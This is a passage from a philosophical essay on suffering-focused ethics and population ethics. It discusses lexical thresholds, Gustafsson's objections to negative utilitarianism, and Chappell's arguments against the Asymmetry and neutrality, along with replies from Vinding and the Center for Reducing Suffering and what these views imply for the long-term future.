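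X ≻ X + Y + nL

Since T is worse than nL, replacing the n slightly bad lives with one tortured life makes the right-hand side worse still:

X ≻ X + Y + T

This is the lexical threshold view. Mogensen does not endorse it, and he regards its apparent support for extinction as the strongest objection to it, but he thinks the ways of avoiding it are hard to accept too. Classical utilitarians reject the first claim. On their view, if a tortured life is at −10,000 and a slightly bad one at −1, ten billion tortured lives are less bad than 100 trillion and one slightly bad lives. Many people find that very hard to believe. Rejecting the second claim means accepting that some lives are so good that they can justify any number of slightly bad ones. The argument also assumes that we can compare every pair of populations. Mogensen finds it plausible that we cannot, but giving up that assumption still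 leaves a weaker threshold, on which no number of good lives can make up for, say, ten billion tortured ones.

*Against negative utilitarianism* (Gustafsson 2022) raises a different objection to strict negative utilitarianism. Suppose we can either give everyone a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick, or give one person a century of torture and everyone else a century with neither pleasure nor pain. If the torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, strict negative utilitarians must choose the torture once the population exceeds a billion. Yet everyone seems to be better off with the bliss, including the person who would otherwise be tortured.

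In its *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that this example doesn't apply to lexical versions of the view, on which torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. It also offers a counterexample to classical utilitarianism, a choice between two outcomes. In the first, everyone lives for a century with neither pleasure nor pain. In the second, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the one person's century of torture, so classical utilitarians have to choose the second outcome. The Center doubts that most people would want the life of half torture and half pleasure, and cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not endure one minute of intense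 suffering for any number of extra happy years.

This is a serious challenge, but I don't think it matches Gustafsson's example. By the classical measure, the bliss in his example is better for everyone, whereas the Center's example sacrifices one person for the rest. The Center can reply that a life without pain is already better than bliss followed by a pinprick. That reply depends on denying that bliss is good in itself, which many lexical threshold theorists do not deny.

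Gustafsson has a separate example for lexical threshold theorists. In one outcome, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person then suffers the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. These theorists apparently have to choose the century of pain, however many people would suffer it.

Bentham's Bulldog reaches a similar objection by small steps. The argument starts with a headache as bad as torture, at 100,000 units of pain. Five headaches of 99,999 units would surely be worse in total, and 25 headaches of 99,998 units would be worse still. After 99,900 steps, a huge number of mild headaches, of 100 units each, are together worse than the torture. If enough happiness can outweigh the mild headaches, it can outweigh the torture too. The argument has the same structure as Pummer's argument against prioritarians.

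Lexical threshold theorists can accept a sharp boundary. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests one between mere discomfort and genuine pain, and notes that classical utilitarians also draw a sharp line, since they hold that the slightest pain is worse than any number of neutral experiences. But neutral experiences have no badness to add up, whereas each pain just below the boundary has some. The Center also suggests that extreme suffering could be worse than any amount of mild suffering without a sharp boundary between them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that without a boundary, every step in the argument from extreme to mild suffering holds. That doesn't follow, because there may be steps in the middle of the scale where neither side is worse than the other. The threshold theorist then has to give up the assumption that we can always compare two outcomes, which is also the structural assumption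 Mogensen is most willing to question.

A commenter on *Against Negative Utilitarianism* suggests doing without a threshold and holding that bliss can in principle outweigh torture, but only in astronomical amounts. On this view, if suffering counts more than a million times as much as happiness, we should still give NUM its few seconds of relief, even if that means giving up a million pleasant evenings. The argument by small steps doesn't apply, because there is no threshold.

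## Chappell's defence of positive value, the replies, and the long-term future

Even a minimalist, who thinks that nothing is good in itself, can accept the verdict on NUM. Chappell argues against minimalists in his work on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and what their lives should be like. He mainly targets the Asymmetry, the claim that adding bad lives makes the world worse but adding good lives does not make it better. In *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, Chappell (2016) describes it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create miserable people, but none to create happy people for their own sake. Many philosophers regard this as common sense, even if they doubt that anyone can justify it in theory. Chappell thinks it seems intuitive mainly because people confuse it with more plausible claims.

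### Good lives at the price of an apple

Chappell's first premise, which he calls "Awesome Lives", is that it is good in itself for awesome lives to come into existence. An awesome life is one of very high quality, by whatever standards the reader thinks relevant. His second premise is that we generally have some moral reason to make the world better. It follows that we have some moral reason to bring awesome lives into existence, which contradicts the Asymmetry.

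Chappell thinks people resist the premise mainly because they fear it would oblige them to have children. But something can be good without being a duty. Most of us think we needn't give all we can to the global poor because that is too much to ask, not because their welfare is worthless. Chappell explains our freedom not to have children in the same way. Pregnancy alone is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and afterwards the parents must raise the child or give it up. Even people who want children should be free to decide for themselves, just as a duty to have sex would be objectionable even for people who enjoy it. Not creating a miserable child, by contrast, rarely requires much sacrifice. So we can say that it is wrong to create a miserable child and permissible not to create a happy one, without denying that the happy life would be good.

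If the sacrifice involved explains our reactions, they should change when no sacrifice is required. Chappell tests this with a case he first described in a blog post, *A Distant Realm* (2015). A colony of happy, flourishing people will come into existence in a distant and otherwise inaccessible place unless you eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong.

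Chappell makes eating the apple prevent the colony because he wants to compare the duty not to create miserable people, which is a duty to refrain from something, with another duty to refrain. But this may introduce a bias of its own. The colony will exist by default, so eating the apple can feel like taking something away from its members. We could check for this by reversing the case, so that the colony appears only if you eat the apple. If Chappell is right, you should still have good reason to eat it, since eating it requires almost no sacrifice.

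Chappell accepts a "Weak Asymmetry", on which we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones. One argument for it starts with Ann, whose life is close to neutral. We can either make her life much better for several decades or create Ben, who would have an equally good life of similar length. It seems clear that we should help Ann. The philosopher Melinda Roberts explains this by giving the benefits of coming into existence no weight. Chappell thinks we need only give them less weight. Ann may come first because she is badly off, which is the prioritarian idea he later used to explain reactions to NUM. Or she may come first because she exists whatever we choose, in which case we can partly discount Ben's interest in coming into existence. Chappell suggests that we should not discount a miserable person's interest in never existing, because once that person existed, he would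 be as real as Ann, and we would predictably regret having done so.

Someone who gives suffering extra weight can accept all of this. Chappell's argument is a problem only for people who think good new lives have no value.

### Isolated lives and real ones

Magnus Vinding responds in *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering and included in his collection *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023). He suggests that we find Awesome Lives plausible because happy people usually do a lot for others, and we intuitively keep counting these effects even though the premise excludes them. To exclude them from our judgment too, we can imagine that each new person lives in an isolated simulation and never affects anyone else. Vinding thinks many people will then find the premise considerably less plausible.

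This test is hard to interpret, because isolation also rules out real friendship and love, which many people consider part of a good life. If we care less about creating isolated lives, that may be because those lives are worse. The apple case already excludes any effect on the rest of us, since the realm is inaccessible. The colonists can still help each other, but on a minimalist view this help only reduces problems that would never arise if the colony didn't exist, so it gives no reason to spare the apple.

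Vinding also mentions views on which it is good to satisfy people's interests if they exist, but no better to create people whose interests will be satisfied. Similarly, we should keep the promises we make, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them. Supporters of such views can explain why Ann takes priority over Ben, but they still have to say that the colony gives you no reason to leave the apple alone.

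Vinding then asks whether the colonists' lives contain heartbreak, loss and death, as even the best real lives do. If they don't, he says, the case has little relevance to having children in the real world. If they do, we may have strong reasons to eat the apple and prevent these harms, since the colony's absence would not be a problem for anyone. Chappell can stipulate that the colonists' lives are free of these harms, because one case in which we have reason to create happy people is enough to refute the claim that we never do.

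The implications for real parents depend on how good real lives are. In another essay in his collection, Vinding cites a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who asked students at random moments, through their phones, whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger admits that the data are not significant, and people may also decline to relive a pleasant moment because once was enough.

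Finally, Vinding points out that we could use the resources needed to create good lives to prevent extreme suffering instead. He thinks it reasonable to hold that we can never justify creating good lives over preventing such suffering, even if those lives are good in themselves. He is right that Chappell's paper contains no argument against this "practical Asymmetry", because leaving an apple uneaten uses up nothing that could help anyone. But if this means that no number of good lives could justify leaving one case of extreme suffering unprevented, it is a form of lexical priority and faces the same objections as thresholds. Many classical utilitarians could accept the more modest claim that, in today's world, we do more good by preventing suffering than by creating people.

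### The barren rock and the void

Chappell has also argued against neutrality, the view that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse. Some people adopt it to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. He objects that neutrality makes a utopia no better than a lifeless rock, and implies that a good enough party for everyone now alive could make up for the loss of all future generations. The party may be less tempting if we imagine Cleopatra facing the same choice two thousand years ago, since we are among the people she would have traded away.

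Critics reply that when we imagine Cleopatra's choice, we can't help imagining losing the lives we already have, whereas people who never exist lose nothing. They also think the party makes present people's interests look frivolous, when their freedom or lives might be at stake. Chappell agrees that existing people needn't make extreme sacrifices to create new ones. But he thinks we can say this without denying that the new lives would be good, just as we may keep both kidneys without denying that patients who need one matter.

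He presses the same objection within a single life. If extra happy time adds no value, an early death seems to do no harm. Vinding reasoned similarly when he was a classical utilitarian. He thought that death is bad because it results in less happy life, so failing to create a happy person must be just as bad. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and failing to create someone involves neither.

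Chappell agrees that death is partly bad because it thwarts our plans, but he thinks this can be only a small part of the harm. Otherwise, a child who lived happily and died painlessly might have been better off never existing, just because death interrupted the child's plans. He finds that hard to believe. Minimalists who count frustrated plans as bad have to accept this conclusion when they consider the child's life in isolation, because on their view no amount of happiness can make up for the frustration.

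In *Don't Void Your Pets*, Chappell refers to his essay "Don't Valorize the Void", which he says warns against a "nihilism-adjacent philosophical pathology" in which people emphasise moral negatives, neglect positive value and come to see non-existence as an ideal. His example is Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, who love their dogs but think domestication violates animals' rights and we should therefore bring no more pets into existence. Chappell replies that it isn't friendly to a happy animal to argue that it should not exist. People who put suffering first may object on grounds other than rights, since the pet industry also produces many neglected and abandoned animals, as one commenter pointed out. Chappell treats harm to others as a separate question.

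In *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?*, the Center for Reducing Suffering replies that the general charge applies only to minimalist views. People who think happiness is good, but less important than suffering, prefer a utopia to a void as long as the utopia contains no extreme suffering. Others think the two matter equally in themselves, but that we have stronger duties to relieve suffering than to make happy people happier. They can prefer the utopia too. The Center adds that even minimalists value the absence of suffering rather than emptiness for its own sake, and would count a utopia without suffering among the best possible worlds.

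Minimalists still have to say that the utopia is no better than the barren rock, and if the utopia contained a single brief headache, they would have to rank the rock higher. The Center tries to make this indifference easier to understand by suggesting that much of what we call pleasure is relief from craving or disturbance, so the highest wellbeing may be a kind of tranquillity. That seems true of the pleasure of a cold drink on a hot day, but less true of the pleasure of laughing at an unexpected joke.

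### Hell for the sake of happiness

The Center also argues that total utilitarianism, as population ethicists call the classical view, has implications at least as hard to accept. One is the "very repugnant conclusion". In one world, a million people are at +100. In another, a million people are in torment at −1,000 and 1.2 billion others have lives barely worth living, at +1. Total welfare is 100 million in the first world and 200 million in the second, so total utilitarians have to prefer the second.

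The other implication is "creating hell to please the blissful". Suppose that over a billion people are at +99, where +100 is the best possible life, and that we can raise them all to +100 by creating a million people at −1,000. The new people add a billion units of suffering, but the blissful gain more than a billion units of happiness, so on the total view, creating the hell is an improvement.

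Chappell is sympathetic to the total view but does not fully accept it. He notes that the first problem also arises within a single life, if enough barely pleasant moments can make up for terrible agony. Avoiding that requires a theory that gives more weight to the quality of moments than to their quantity. He thinks we could then extend the theory to whole populations without becoming neutral about new lives. This is a promising answer to the very repugnant conclusion, where lives barely worth living compensate for the torment. It helps less with the second case, because the people who gain already have superb lives. Limiting how good a life can be, as Chappell does when he discusses Nozick's monster, does not solve this case either, since each of the billion people still gains a unit below the limit. To solve it, we would have to give the tormented lexical priority or deny that tiny gains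 to very fortunate people can together outweigh torment.

Minimalists avoid both conclusions because they don't think happiness can compensate for anything. But those who add up suffering across people face a version of Gustafsson's pinprick case, in which they have to create one hellish life to spare enough other people a pinprick each. In its *Minimalist Axiologies Series*, the Center argues that the minimalist versions of these conclusions are the least repugnant. The hellish life would at least prevent other suffering, whereas in the utilitarian case it only makes happy people happier. Many people will still find it hard to accept that preventing a billion pinpricks could justify creating a hellish life.

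### A mostly happy future

If humanity survives and settles space, far more people may live in the future than have lived so far. Chappell thinks that even if each possible happy life gives us only a weak reason to create it, so many weak reasons add up to an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. But a larger civilisation could also contain far more suffering. People who put suffering first therefore worry about s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

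In an online discussion of the barren-rock argument, a commenter told Chappell that settling space would probably produce many miserable lives along with many more blissful ones, and that the bliss did not make the misery acceptable. Chappell replied that some people might regret all of existence, even in an "approximate utopia", because they think a small proportion of very unhappy lives trumps everything good about it. He strongly disagreed with these values and did not expect to settle the dispute. The commenter conceded that defences of the Asymmetry fail unless they give suffering lexical priority.

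An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a future contains 10 billion lives, 99.9% of them at +50 and 0.1% at −500. The alternative is no future lives, which has a value of zero. The table gives the totals in billions of units.

| | Happy lives | Miserable lives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +499.5 | −5 | +494.5 |
| New happy lives count half | +249.75 | −5 | +244.75 |
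| Suffering counts 100 times as much | +499.5 | −500 | −0.5 |

The second row applies Chappell's Weak Asymmetry in one way, and the future still comes out very good. Someone who gives suffering extra weight would prefer no future only if that weight were above 99.9. On a lexical threshold view that places −500 beyond the threshold, no number of happy lives could make this future better than none. The same would be true if only one of the 10 billion lives were that bad.

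Chappell might ask us to imagine that we have an equal chance of living any of the lives in the invented future, where the average life is at +49.45 and the chance of a miserable one is one in a thousand. He uses this device in the comments on *Don't Void Your Pets* to defend Le Guin's Omelas, arguing that it would be prudent to gamble on living there even at the risk of being the suffering child. Another commenter replied that not everyone would take that gamble. Even if we would all take such a gamble for ourselves, ten million people would actually end up with the miserable lives, and none of them would have agreed to the risk.

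The numbers also depend on the assumption that a miserable life is only ten times as bad as a happy one is good. If each miserable life has a wellbeing of −50,000 instead, the plain sum is −0.5 billion, and classical utilitarians prefer no future too. So people who agree about how to add up wellbeing can still disagree about such a future because they disagree about how bad torture is for the person who suffers it.

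Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that anyone who finds Omelas repugnant should take this into account when thinking about colonising space. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* roughly estimates a 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it reduces. That estimate leaves out happiness, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still expect colonisation to do more good than harm.

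Even people who accept the estimate may do better by improving the future than by trying to prevent it. If we can raise half of the miserable lives in the example to +50, the total with suffering weighted 100-fold rises from −0.5 billion to +249.75 billion, while preventing the future would raise it only to zero. The same improvement adds 2.75 billion to the plain sum, so classical utilitarians also have reason to support it.

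Lexical threshold theorists and strict negative utilitarians can't use this argument, since preventing the future would avoid all ten million miserable lives instead of half of them. They need other reasons not to seek extinction. Some accept moral rules that forbid killing whatever the consequences. Others appeal to what is likely to reduce suffering in practice. Ajantaival argues in *Minimalist Axiologies* that even on a purely suffering-focused view, it is wise to recognise how much autonomy, cooperation and nonviolence matter for reducing suffering. An attempt to end humanity would violate all three, and if it failed, it could leave a more violent world with fewer people willing to help reduce s-risks. These practical reasons are strong in any realistic case, but they would not apply if everyone freely and painlessly chose to have no more children. Minimalists would then have to say that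 nothing valuable in itself had been lost.
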